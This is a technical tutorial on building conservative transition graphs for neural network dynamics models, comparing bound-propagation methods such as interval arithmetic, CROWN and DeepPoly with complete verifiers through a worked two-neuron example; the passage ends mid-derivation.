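# Computing cell-to-cell transitions of neural dynamics models: linear bound propagation and complete verifiers

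## When one cell can reach another in one step

A neural dynamics model is a trained neural network f that takes the current state x of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and predicts the state one time step later, f(x). Engineers train such models when the physics is too complicated to write down, and then want to prove properties of them, such as that the vehicle never leaves the road if it starts anywhere in a given region. Simulation cannot prove this, because the region contains infinitely many states. A common alternative is to divide the state space into finitely many regions, called cells, work out which cells the model can enter from each cell in one step, and use model-checking software to search the resulting graph exhaustively.

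Two families of methods compute the one-step transitions. Linear bound propagation, used in algorithms such as CROWN and DeepPoly, quickly finds a region certain to contain all the next states, but the region may overlap cells that the model cannot reach in one step. Complete verifiers, which use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) or branch and bound, are slower but determine exactly whether a given transition is possible.

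### From a network to a graph

Each cell here is a box, with one interval for each coordinate of the state. The running example in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) is a unicycle with two position coordinates and a heading. The paper divides each coordinate into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. With six coordinates, the same division would give a million cells.

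For a source cell S, the successor set f(S) is the set of all next states f(x) with x in S. The graph has one vertex for each cell and a transition from S to a target cell T whenever f(S) intersects T, meaning that some x in S has f(x) in T. Such an x is a witness for the transition. Next states can leave the grid, so *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) adds one more vertex for everything outside it. A cell usually has several successors even though f is deterministic, because different states in the cell can move to different cells.

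If the model also takes an action as input, each of finitely many actions gets its own set of transitions, and a continuous range of actions becomes part of the input box. With Gaussian noise, every cell can in principle reach every other, so Adams and colleagues give each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of recording only whether it is possible.

### Missing and spurious transitions

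If the graph contains every transition that the model can make between cells, and a search finds no path from any starting cell to any unsafe cell, then the model is safe. For any trajectory x0, x1, x2 and so on, the cells containing the successive states form a path in the graph, because the model makes a transition between each consecutive pair. A trajectory that reached an unsafe state would therefore give a path from a starting cell to an unsafe cell, and the search found none. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) states the key step as a theorem of behavioural inclusion.

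The argument requires only one thing of the graph, that it contain every real transition. If one is missing, the trajectories that use it have no corresponding path in the graph, so the search can report that a model is safe when it crashes. A spurious transition is one in the graph that no state in the source cell makes. It only adds paths, so it cannot cause a false report of safety. However, the search may then find a path to an unsafe cell that no trajectory follows, and the proof attempt fails even though the model is safe.

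Failed proofs limit what the graph can prove. At the extreme, a graph with a single cell is safe to use but proves nothing, as Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer note. For a more realistic case, *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes an analysis by Cai, Fan and Bak of a system with an image-based neural controller on a grid of 100 × 100 cells. They ran 5,000 simulations per cell to find failures, then used certified bounds to try to prove the remaining cells safe. For 3,868 cells, 38.7% of the space, they found neither a failure nor a proof.

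Both kinds of error occurred in an early experiment on neural controllers. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) examined which actions a controller could choose within each cell. Testing 100 random samples per cell missed an action in one cell, which is the dangerous kind of error. The SMT solver Reluplex reported three extra actions, all of which occurred just outside the cell boundaries.

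Even with many more samples, some transitions can be missed. Peper and colleagues attach a statistical certificate to sampled transitions. In the unicycle example, 12 transitions were seen exactly once in 10,000 random states, which gives 95% confidence that the transitions not yet seen have a total probability below 0.1. With the same confidence, the sample has therefore caught every transition whose probability is 0.1 or more. But a state drawn uniformly from 1,000 equal cells lands in any given cell with probability 0.001, so every transition in the example has a probability of at most 0.001, and the certificate doesn't guarantee that any particular one has been caught. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would take about 85 million samples by the same formula, and rarer transitions could still be missing.

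### Two questions to put to a tool

In an enclosure query, the tool takes one source cell and returns a set guaranteed to contain the successor set. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, the returned set is a box, given by a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate of the next state. Every target cell that the box touches is a candidate successor, meaning it has not yet been ruled out.

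A pair query checks whether any state in a source cell has its next state in a target cell. General-purpose verifiers already accept queries of this form. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) poses verification as the satisfiability problem of deciding whether any input has an output with a given property. For a transition, the input must lie in the source cell, and the property is that the output lies in the target cell. If the verifier returns "satisfiable", it also gives a witness that confirms the transition, and if it returns "unsatisfiable", the transition is ruled out.

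N cells require N enclosure queries and up to N² pair queries. The 100 × 100 grid therefore needs 10,000 enclosure queries and up to 100 million pair queries. At one second per query on a single processor, the enclosure queries would take under three hours and all 100 million pair queries would take more than three years.

The enclosure method still requires comparisons between cells. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, compute one enclosure per cell and then intersect it with every cell of the partition. Most of the time is spent analyzing the network, though, and these intersections require no further analysis of it. The probability bounds of Adams and colleagues at first required solving an optimization problem for every pair of cells, which they considered too much computation for large grids, so they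 put a box around each enclosure and replaced the optimization problems with evaluations of a formula.

### Sound and complete

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two standard terms for a verifier that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. For a pair query, the property to prove is that no state in the source cell steps into the target cell. Deleting a transition whenever the verifier answers "true" therefore removes no real transitions if the verifier is sound, and removes every spurious transition queried if it is also complete.

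Taken alone, completeness is cheap. A program that searches for a counterexample and reports "true" whenever it finds none is complete in this sense, as Szász and colleagues point out, and it is also exactly the kind of program that loses transitions. In what follows, "complete verifier" means one that is sound too and that, given enough time and exact arithmetic, answers every query in its class with yes or no. An enclosure is sound if it contains the whole successor set, and a graph is sound if it omits no transition that the model can make. (The literature on abstraction has its own use of the words: the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) divides finite abstractions themselves into complete and sound ones, which is a statement about graphs and says nothing about solvers.)

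In practice, a verifier can run out of time before it reaches an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for these tools, in which every query has a timeout. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Someone building a transition graph keeps the transition when the answer is "unknown", so the graph stays sound but may be larger than necessary.

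### Why exact answers are expensive

Most of the methods apply to networks that alternate linear layers with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Over a given cell, a neuron's input z ranges over an interval [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases it is linear on the whole cell. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, and the kink at z = 0 lies inside the interval.

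The difficulty comes entirely from unstable neurons. Once each of them is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear map plus a constant (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), and the remaining problem is convex, which solvers handle well. With U unstable neurons there are up to 2^U ways to fix them, and in the worst case an exact method has to check them all. Each neuron that tighter bounds show to be stable halves that number. Smaller cells tend to have fewer unstable neurons, so a finer grid makes each query easier but requires more queries.

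### The model and the physical system

The graph describes the network f, not the physical system that f imitates. It can be extended to cover the physical system if we know an ε such that, for every state x in the cell, the true next state differs from f(x) by at most ε in each coordinate. Enlarging the successor set by ε in every direction then captures the true next states, so a graph built from the enlarged sets is sound for the physical system. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use this idea in continuous time, where they treat the certified error as a disturbance that may take any value within its bound. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, compute such error bounds for given networks. The bound must hold on the whole cell, so neither the average nor the largest error on test data is enough.

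Yang and colleagues instead use ε as a margin inside the target cell. If the box around the successor set lies within a single target cell and stays at least ε away from its walls, the physical system certainly makes that transition. This test doesn't help when the successor set spans several cells, and in that case a sound graph needs the enlargement.

### An example to solve by hand

The following network is an invented example, small enough that pencil and paper give the exact answer. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs:

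- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- f1 = 2·h1 + 2·h2 + 0.5
- f2 = 2·h1 − 2·h2

The grid consists of squares of side 2 centred on points with even integer coordinates, and the source cell is the square around the origin, [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. On that cell, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and there are four combinations of on and off. The diagonals divide the square into four triangles, one for each combination, and f is affine on each triangle.

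| Neurons on | Corners of the part of the source cell | Next state (f1, f2) | Successors of that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | (4·x1 + 0.5, 4·x2) | triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (4.5, 4), (4.5, −4) |
| h1 only | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (2(x1 + x2) + 0.5, 2(x1 + x2)) | segment from (0.5, 0) to (4.5, 4) |
| h2 only | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | (2(x1 − x2) + 0.5, −2(x1 − x2)) | segment from (0.5, 0) to (4.5, −4) |
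| neither | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0) | the point (0.5, 0) |

The two segments are edges of the triangle in the first row and the point is one of its corners, so the successor set is exactly that triangle. It consists of all points (y1, y2) with 0.5 ≤ y1 ≤ 4.5 and |y2| ≤ y1 − 0.5.

In the column of target cells centred on 0, y1 is at most 1, so |y2| is at most 0.5 and the triangle meets only the middle cell. In the column centred on 2, y1 goes up to 3 and |y2| up to 2.5, so the triangle reaches three cells. In the column centred on 4, |y2| goes up to 4, so it reaches five. The source cell therefore has 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 successors. The triangle overlaps the interior of every cell it touches, so this count does not depend on which cell owns a shared boundary. A method that misses any of the nine is unsound, and any transition it reports to another cell is spurious.

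The state (0.5, 0.5) goes to (2.5, 2), which proves the transition to the cell centred on (2, 2). No such witness exists for the cell centred on (0, 2), because that cell starts at y2 = 1 and the triangle reaches only y2 = 0.5 within its column. A complete verifier would return no for this pair query. A box enclosure cannot rule the cell out, because any box around the triangle also covers part of the cell.

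A model error adds cells to the answer only if it is large enough. For any ε below 0.25, the enlarged triangle still meets the same nine cells. At ε = 0.3 it meets thirteen, because it crosses into one more cell above and one more below in each of the first two columns.

One of the nine successors is the source cell itself, since the origin goes to (0.5, 0). The graph therefore contains a path that stays in this cell forever, and a search would return that path as a counterexample to the claim that the system eventually leaves. No trajectory follows this path, because any state reached from within the cell that is still in the cell has x1 ≥ 0.5, so its next f1 is at least 2.5, well outside the cell. The graph contains the path anyway because each transition is possible on its own, and the graph doesn't record where in the cell a trajectory arrived.

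Peper and colleagues allow such a loop to be removed once a calculation like this one proves that every trajectory leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. Here, two steps are enough. Yang and colleagues drop loops on weaker evidence, when no sampled trajectory stays in the cell longer than a chosen number of steps. Sampling doesn't prove that every trajectory leaves, so if an unsampled trajectory stays in the cell for good, their method would remove a transition that the model makes.

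## Bounding a cell's successors with CROWN and DeepPoly

To answer an enclosure query, a tool has to bound each coordinate of the next state from below and above over the whole source cell. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which gives every neuron an interval of possible values. CROWN and DeepPoly instead bound every neuron from below and above with linear functions. Both approaches are sound in exact arithmetic, but the linear functions keep some of the information about how neurons depend on one another, which halves the error in the upper bound on f1 in the two-neuron example above.

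### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic starts from the sides of the source cell and works forward through the network. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], multiplying by a negative number swaps the two ends, and ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. For a layer with weight matrix W, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) splits W into its positive and negative entries. The new lower bounds are the positive entries times the previous layer's lower bounds, plus the negative entries times its upper bounds. Swapping the previous layer's lower and upper bounds in this calculation gives the new upper bounds. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

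In the example, let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs of the two neurons. Both lie in [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2], and interval arithmetic bounds f1 = 2·h1 + 2·h2 + 0.5 by [0.5, 8.5]. The true range is [0.5, 4.5]. To reach 8.5, both neurons would have to output 2 at the same state, which requires x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, and therefore x1 = 2, outside the cell. The bound is loose because the intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x1. Lemesle and colleagues give a minimal example of this loss, in which x lies in [−1, 1] and interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−2, 2].

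For f2 = 2·h1 − 2·h2, intervals give [−4, 4], which is exact here. The state (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so f2 = 4, and the state (1, −1) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 2, so f2 = −4. Interval bounds are rarely exact in deeper networks, because each layer's bounds treat every combination of values in the previous layer's intervals as possible.

### One line above and one line below

Linear bound propagation begins by replacing each ReLU with linear functions. Suppose we already know that a neuron's input z lies in [l, u] for every state in the cell. These are its pre-activation bounds. A stable neuron needs no approximation. For an unstable one, where l < 0 < u, we use two lines:

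- upper line: ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
- lower line: ReLU(z) ≥ α·z, for any slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of ReLU. Because ReLU is convex, its graph lies on or below that line between those points. The lower line, α·z, stays on or below ReLU because it is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The upper line is furthest from ReLU at the kink, z = 0, where the gap is −l·u/(u − l). In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is 0.5·z + 1 and the gap at the kink is 1.

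### Substituting back to the input

To bound f1 from above, note that h1 and h2 both have positive coefficients in it. Replacing them with their upper lines can only increase the total:

f1 ≤ 2(0.5·z1 + 1) + 2(0.5·z2 + 1) + 0.5 = z1 + z2 + 4.5

Substituting z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 then gives f1 ≤ 2·x1 + 4.5, which is at most 6.5 on the cell. The two x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with interval bounds.

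In f2 = 2·h1 − 2·h2, the coefficient of h2 is negative, so an upper bound on f2 requires a lower bound on h2. We replace h1 by its upper line and h2 by its lower line, which gives f2 ≤ z1 + 2 − 2α·z2. With α = 0 this becomes x1 + x2 + 2, which is at most 4. In general, for an upper bound we replace a neuron by its upper line where its coefficient is positive and by its lower line where its coefficient is negative. For a lower bound we reverse the choice.

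In a deeper network, each replacement turns an expression in one layer's outputs into an expression in that layer's inputs. Those inputs are linear functions of the previous layer's outputs, so we substitute those functions and repeat until only the input x is left. This gives two linear functions of x that bound the network's output on the whole cell. If the cell has centre c and half-widths r, the maximum of a·x + d over the cell is a·c + d + Σ|a_i|·r_i and the minimum is a·c + d − Σ|a_i|·r_i, so no optimization solver is needed. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They prove that these bounds are valid and give similar formulas for input regions of other shapes, such as balls.

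We compute the pre-activation bounds l and u with the same procedure. For the first layer, z is a linear function of x, so l and u are exact. For each later layer, we treat the neuron's input as the output of a shorter network and substitute back to x. We have to process the layers in order because the lines in one layer depend on its l and u, which depend on the lines in all earlier layers.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced DeepPoly, work through a network that starts with the same h1 and h2 on the same cell and then adds another hidden layer, g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and g2 = ReLU(h1 − h2). Its first output is y = g1 + g2 + 1. Substitution puts h1 + h2 in [0, 3], so g1 is stable, and h1 − h2 in [−2, 2], so g2 is not. With slope 0 for every lower line, the upper bound on y unfolds as follows:

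- y ≤ (h1 + h2) + 0.5(h1 − h2) + 2 = 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2
- y ≤ 1.5(0.5·z1 + 1) + 0.5(0.5·z2 + 1) + 2 = 0.75·z1 + 0.25·z2 + 4
- y ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, which is at most 5.5 on the cell

The true maximum is 5, at the state (1, 1), and interval arithmetic gives 7.

Substituting backward can give tighter bounds than working forward, which means computing an upper and a lower linear function of x for each neuron and combining them at the next layer. In this network, the forward method gives only y ≤ 6. It uses the upper line for h2 when bounding h1 + h2 from above and the lower line for h2 when bounding h1 − h2 from above, although h2 has a single value at any given state. The backward method first collects the terms in h2, which have a total coefficient of 0.5, and then uses only one line. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural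 Dynamics*, chose CROWN-style backward bounds for the neural parts of robot dynamics models for this reason. They report that backward bounds are often much tighter than forward ones and take moderately more computation.

### Choosing the lower slope

Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN to certify that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. They built on Fast-Lin, which uses parallel upper and lower lines with slope u/(u − l). Singh and colleagues developed DeepPoly from abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that tracks sets of possible values through a program. For ReLU networks, the two methods perform almost the same computation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, treat them as one method of solving a common relaxed problem. They note that DeepPoly also accounts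 for floating-point rounding, which a later section covers.

Both methods set α separately for each neuron to minimize the area between the two lines. The region is a triangle of area u(u − l)/2 when α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 when α = 1. Slope 0 is therefore better when u < −l, and slope 1 when u > −l. Keeping both lower lines would be tighter, but each substitution through an unstable neuron could then produce two expressions instead of one. Singh and colleagues rule this out because the number of constraints could explode. Choosing α adaptively let Zhang and colleagues certify perturbations up to 26% larger than with Fast-Lin's parallel lines.

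The smallest area does not always give the best bound. For the lower bound on f1, substitution with slopes α1 and α2 gives

f1 ≥ 2α1·z1 + 2α2·z2 + 0.5 = 2(α1 + α2)·x1 + 2(α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5

The minimum over the cell is 0.5 − 4·max(α1, α2). With both slopes at 0 the bound is 0.5, which is exact, and with both at 1 it falls to −3.5. In the example u = −l, so the two areas are equal and the rule allows either slope. As published, DeepPoly breaks the tie with slope 0 and CROWN with slope 1, so two nearly identical algorithms return lower bounds that differ by 4. CROWN's bound is then looser than the one from interval arithmetic, which is 0.5. A tool can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one, since any bound from a sound method is valid.

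A better remedy is to optimize the slopes α. *Fast and Complete* (2020) did this with gradient steps to tighten linear bounds, and the algorithm is now called α-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes it as a loop. Each round computes the output bound, differentiates it with respect to every slope, moves the slopes a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, and clips them to [0, 1]. Running T rounds takes T full backward passes. DeepPoly corresponds to zero rounds with each slope fixed at 0 or 1. The bound is valid for every α in [0, 1], so the loop can stop at any time without losing soundness.

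In the example, gradient steps from α = 1 reach α = 0 and recover the exact lower bound. Sometimes the best slope lies strictly between 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its minimum on [−1, 1] is 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with the lower line αx gives (α − 1/2)·x, whose minimum on the same interval is −|α − 1/2|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −1/2, while slope 1/2 gives the exact bound of 0. Different outputs can also need different slopes, so a tool can optimize a separate set for each bound it computes.

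### Smooth activations and other operations

The substitution also works for activation functions other than ReLU, because it requires only one line above the function and one line below it on [l, u]. Zhang and colleagues derive such lines for tanh, the sigmoid and arctan, which are all convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the function is concave on the whole interval, the chord between the endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. If the function is convex there, the chord lies above it and any tangent lies below. On [0, 1], for instance, tanh lies above the chord 0.762·z and below 0.786·z + 0.069, its tangent at 0.5, and the two lines are never more than 0.1 apart.

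If the interval contains 0, the upper line starts at the curve's left endpoint and is tangent to the curve at some point d ≥ 0. A binary search finds d, and if d is greater than u, the upper line is the chord instead. The lower line is the mirror image, starting at the right endpoint and tangent at some d ≤ 0. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, these activations took about 20% longer than ReLU.

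Dynamics models often combine a network with known physics, such as the product of a vehicle's speed and the sine of its heading. Li and colleagues also describe linear bounds for these operations. For a product x·y, with x at least l_x and y at least l_y, the inequality (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 expands into x·y ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y, which gives a lower bound linear in x and y. The other corners of the box of possible values give one more lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way. For the sine, the bounds are again chords and tangents, chosen by where the curve is concave or convex.

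### Residual models as one graph

Many dynamics models predict the change in the state and add it to the current state, so the next state is x + dt·NN(x), where NN is the network and dt is the length of the time step. Bounding NN(x) with a verifier and then adding the cell's interval outside the verifier gives sound bounds but ignores the dependence between x and NN(x).

For example, if a one-dimensional model has dt = 0.1 and its network has learned NN(x) = −x, the next state is 0.9·x. From the source cell [−1, 1], the model always lands in [−0.9, 0.9], inside the same cell. Bounding the state and the network term separately gives [−1, 1] + [−0.1, 0.1] = [−1.1, 1.1], even with exact bounds on the network, which adds false transitions to the cells on both sides. The width of a sum of intervals is the sum of their widths, so for every such model the separate bounds are at least as wide as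 the source cell, however strongly the network pulls the state back.

The remedy is to give the tool the whole expression x + dt·NN(x) as one computation graph, in which x feeds both the network and the final addition. The backward pass of Li and colleagues handles such graphs by adding up the coefficients from every operation that uses a node before moving on to that node's inputs. The coefficient of x is then the sum of 1 from the addition and dt times some coefficient from the network. In the example, this is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the bound is exact. Their tutorial computes one-step bounds for a model of this form with two hidden layers of 16 neurons.

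### The convex relaxation barrier

The upper bound of 6.5 on f1 is still 2 too high. Tuning α can't lower it, because it depends only on the upper lines. Tighter pre-activation bounds can't lower it either, because the inputs to both neurons actually span the full range from −2 to 2. The only option left within this approach is to stop requiring one lower line per neuron and solve an optimization problem over all the constraints at once.

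The tightest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU on [l, u] is the triangle defined by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). If we impose these constraints on every neuron and keep the linear layers as exact equations, maximizing an output becomes a linear program. Its optimum is at least as tight as the bound from back-substitution with the same pre-activation bounds, since every lower line α·z follows from h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. On f1, however, the optimum is also 6.5. At the state (1, 0), both neurons have z = 1, and the constraints allow both to output 0.5·1 + 1 = 1.5, which gives an objective of 2·1.5 + 2·1.5 + 0.5 = 6.5. The true value at that state is 4.5, because both neurons actually output 1.

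Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They showed that a large class of earlier methods, including CROWN, DeepPoly and several based on dual problems, can never give a tighter answer than the linear program with the best relaxation of each activation. They then used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure how far the linear program's bounds are from the exact answer. They bounded the fraction of handwritten digits that a network could misclassify under some perturbation of a given size. On a normally trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, a fast closed-form method gave an upper bound of 75.9%, the linear program gave 65.7%, and a MILP solver with an hour per problem gave 48.7%. On a network trained to make the relaxation tight, at a different perturbation size, the linear program gave an upper bound of 17.2% and the exact answer was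 14.5%.

These figures come from image classifiers with hundreds of inputs, so we can't use them to predict the gap for a dynamics model with a few inputs and small cells. They do show that the barrier can matter a lot in practice and that its effect depends heavily on how the network was trained.

The loss in this example comes from bounding each neuron separately. The source cell only allows pairs (z1, z2) with |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, but the two triangles together allow every pair in the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. A joint constraint on both neurons gives a tighter bound. At the four corners of the source cell, h1 + h2 equals x1 + 1. Since h1 + h2 is a convex function of x and x1 + 1 is linear, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 holds on the whole cell. The separate upper lines only give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2. With the joint constraint, f1 ≤ 2(x1 + 1) + 0.5, which is at most 4.5, the exact maximum. MN-BaB, one of the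 tools that Lemesle and colleagues survey, adds multi-neuron constraints of this kind to DeepPoly. Choosing which neurons to group is difficult, since a layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time, by relaxing each ReLU together with the linear layer that feeds it. The constraints can then involve the individual inputs as well as their weighted sum z. In the example, x1 is at most 1, so h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, and h2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2 and again f1 ≤ 4.5. The paper reports that a fast propagation algorithm using such inequalities surpassed the strongest possible method restricted by the barrier.

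| Method | Range for f1 | Range for f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0.5, 8.5] | [−4, 4] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 (DeepPoly's choice) | [0.5, 6.5] | [−4, 4] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 (Fast-Lin's choice) | [−1.5, 6.5] | [−4, 4] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 (CROWN's choice at a tie) | [−3.5, 6.5] | [−6, 6] |
| Linear program over separate triangles | [0.5, 6.5] | [−4, 4] |
| Linear program with the joint constraint | [0.5, 4.5] | [−4, 4] |
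| True range | [0.5, 4.5] | [−4, 4] |

### Cost in width and depth

For a network with m layers of n neurons each, interval arithmetic takes on the order of m·n² operations. CROWN takes on the order of m²·n³, according to Zhang and colleagues. Bounding all n neurons of layer k requires a backward pass through k layers, and each step multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Summing over all layers gives the factor m². In their experiments, computing a certified bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core.

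Most of this work goes into the pre-activation bounds. A dynamics model with d state coordinates needs a final backward pass for only d outputs, which takes about d·m·n² operations. Using interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the outputs therefore removes the n³ term, but the wider pre-activation bounds loosen the lines that bound each ReLU. With a single hidden layer, the output bounds are just as tight, because interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds on the inputs to the first layer's ReLUs.

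The linear program takes much more computation. Salman and colleagues solved a separate pair of linear programs for every hidden neuron to get the best pre-activation bounds, and spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 machines. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) also reports that linear programs took much longer than its bound propagation on image classifiers. That difference is multiplied by the number of source cells in the grid, which can be in the thousands or millions.

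### Why smaller cells give tighter bounds

A smaller source cell narrows the pre-activation intervals. Neurons that remain unstable have tighter upper lines, because the gap at the kink, −l·u/(u − l), is at most a quarter of the interval's width. Other neurons become stable and cause no error.

Suppose a finer grid divides the example's source cell into squares of side s, with an even number along each edge. Each square that a diagonal of the source cell passes through contains one unstable neuron, and the other squares contain none. The worst upper bound on f1 over all the squares is 4.5 + s, which is 5.5 for s = 1 and 5 for s = 0.5, so halving the side halves the error. The share of squares with an unstable neuron also falls, from all four on a 2 × 2 grid to 200 of 10,000 on a 100 × 100 grid.

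If every neuron is stable on a cell, the network is a single linear function there, so the substitution makes no approximations and gives the exact range of each coordinate. For example, on the square with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.5], both neurons are on and f1 = 4·x1 + 0.5, so the true range of f1 is [2.5, 4.5]. Linear bounds give this range, but interval arithmetic gives [1.5, 5.5] because it still does not account for the inputs that z1 and z2 share.

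Smooth activations are not exactly linear on an interval, except in trivial cases, so some error remains. But because they have no kink, the error falls faster as the interval narrows. If the function is concave or convex on [l, u], the chord is at most M(u − l)²/8 away from the curve, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on that interval. Halving the interval's width therefore divides that bound by four.

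## Turning output bounds into a list of candidate cells

The bounds on the next state form a box, and the target cells that overlap it are the candidate successors. Listing those cells takes little time compared with computing the bounds. The length of the list depends on how tight the bounds are and on the shape of the enclosure. In the two-neuron example, even the smallest possible box overlaps 15 cells, although the model can reach only nine.

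### Finding the cells that a box overlaps

On a regular grid, a short calculation gives the overlapping cells directly. Suppose the grid divides coordinate i into intervals of width w, starting from the value o and numbered from 0. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) defines such grids with half-open intervals, so interval j contains the values from o + j·w up to, but not including, o + (j + 1)·w. If the box extends from a to b in this coordinate, it overlaps the intervals numbered

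floor((a − o)/w) to floor((b − o)/w),

where floor rounds down to a whole number. The candidates are all the combinations of one overlapping interval from each coordinate.

In the example, linear bounds with all lower slopes at 0 put f1 in [0.5, 6.5] and f2 in [−4, 4]. If the cell centred on 0 gets number 0 in both coordinates, then o = −1 and w = 2. For f1 the formula rounds 0.75 and 3.75 down to 0 and 3, and for f2 it rounds −1.5 and 2.5 down to −2 and 2. The candidates are therefore the 20 cells in columns 0 to 3 and rows −2 to 2.

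The calculation takes two divisions per coordinate for each box, however many cells the grid has. Comparing each of N boxes with all N cells would take N² comparisons, or a trillion on a grid of a million cells. A tool can also save a lot of memory in higher dimensions by storing only the first and last interval number in each coordinate instead of the full list. A box that spans three intervals in each of six coordinates overlaps 729 cells, and one that spans four overlaps 4,096. Bounds slightly too wide in every coordinate can therefore make the list more than five times as long.

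*Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) uses closed intervals instead, so neighbouring cells share a face. A box that ends exactly on a face then overlaps the cells on both sides, so the first interval number becomes ceil((a − o)/w) − 1, where ceil rounds up.

If the intervals have unequal widths but the grid lines still run across the whole domain, a binary search among the lines replaces the division. A partition made by repeatedly cutting cells in two has no such lines, but the cuts form a tree that can be searched instead. The search starts from the whole domain and enters each half only if the box overlaps it, so it skips most of the partition when the box is small. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) allows any convex polytope as a cell. A tree of bounding boxes still narrows the search, but the final test of whether the box overlaps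 a cell requires solving a linear program.

### States that leave the grid

If the box extends past the edge of the grid in any coordinate, the source cell also gets a transition to the extra "outside" cell, and the interval numbers stop at the edge. Adams and colleagues make the outside cell absorbing, so the system stays there once it has left the grid. This is sound as long as leaving counts as a failure. If trajectories may leave and come back, the outside cell needs a transition to every cell they could re-enter, which means every cell if there are no bounds on f outside the grid.

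Loose bounds are especially harmful at the edge of the grid. Suppose the example's grid covers only [−5, 5] × [−5, 5]. The box reaches f1 = 6.5, so the source cell gets 15 candidates on the grid and a transition to the outside. The real successors go no further than f1 = 4.5, so the outside transition is spurious. That transition alone prevents a proof that the model stays on the grid.

### What a box leaves out

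A box gives the range of each coordinate separately. In the example, the exact ranges are [0.5, 4.5] for f1 and [−4, 4] for f2. The resulting box includes the point (0.5, 4), although f2 can equal 4 only when f1 equals 4.5. The box overlaps 15 cells, in three columns of five. Six of these candidates are spurious, and better bounds on f1 or f2 alone can't remove them, because the bounds are already exact.

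The loss is larger when the successor set is long, thin and at an angle to the axes. A straight segment that spans ten intervals in each of two coordinates crosses at most 19 cells, while its bounding box covers 100. *Learning on Abstract Domains* mentions octagons and general polyhedra, which can follow such sets more closely, but uses intervals because they are simple and efficient.

### Bounding extra directions

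Linear bound propagation can bound any linear combination of the outputs in the same way as a single output. For the difference f2 − f1, we first collect the terms:

f2 − f1 = (2·h1 − 2·h2) − (2·h1 + 2·h2 + 0.5) = −4·h2 − 0.5

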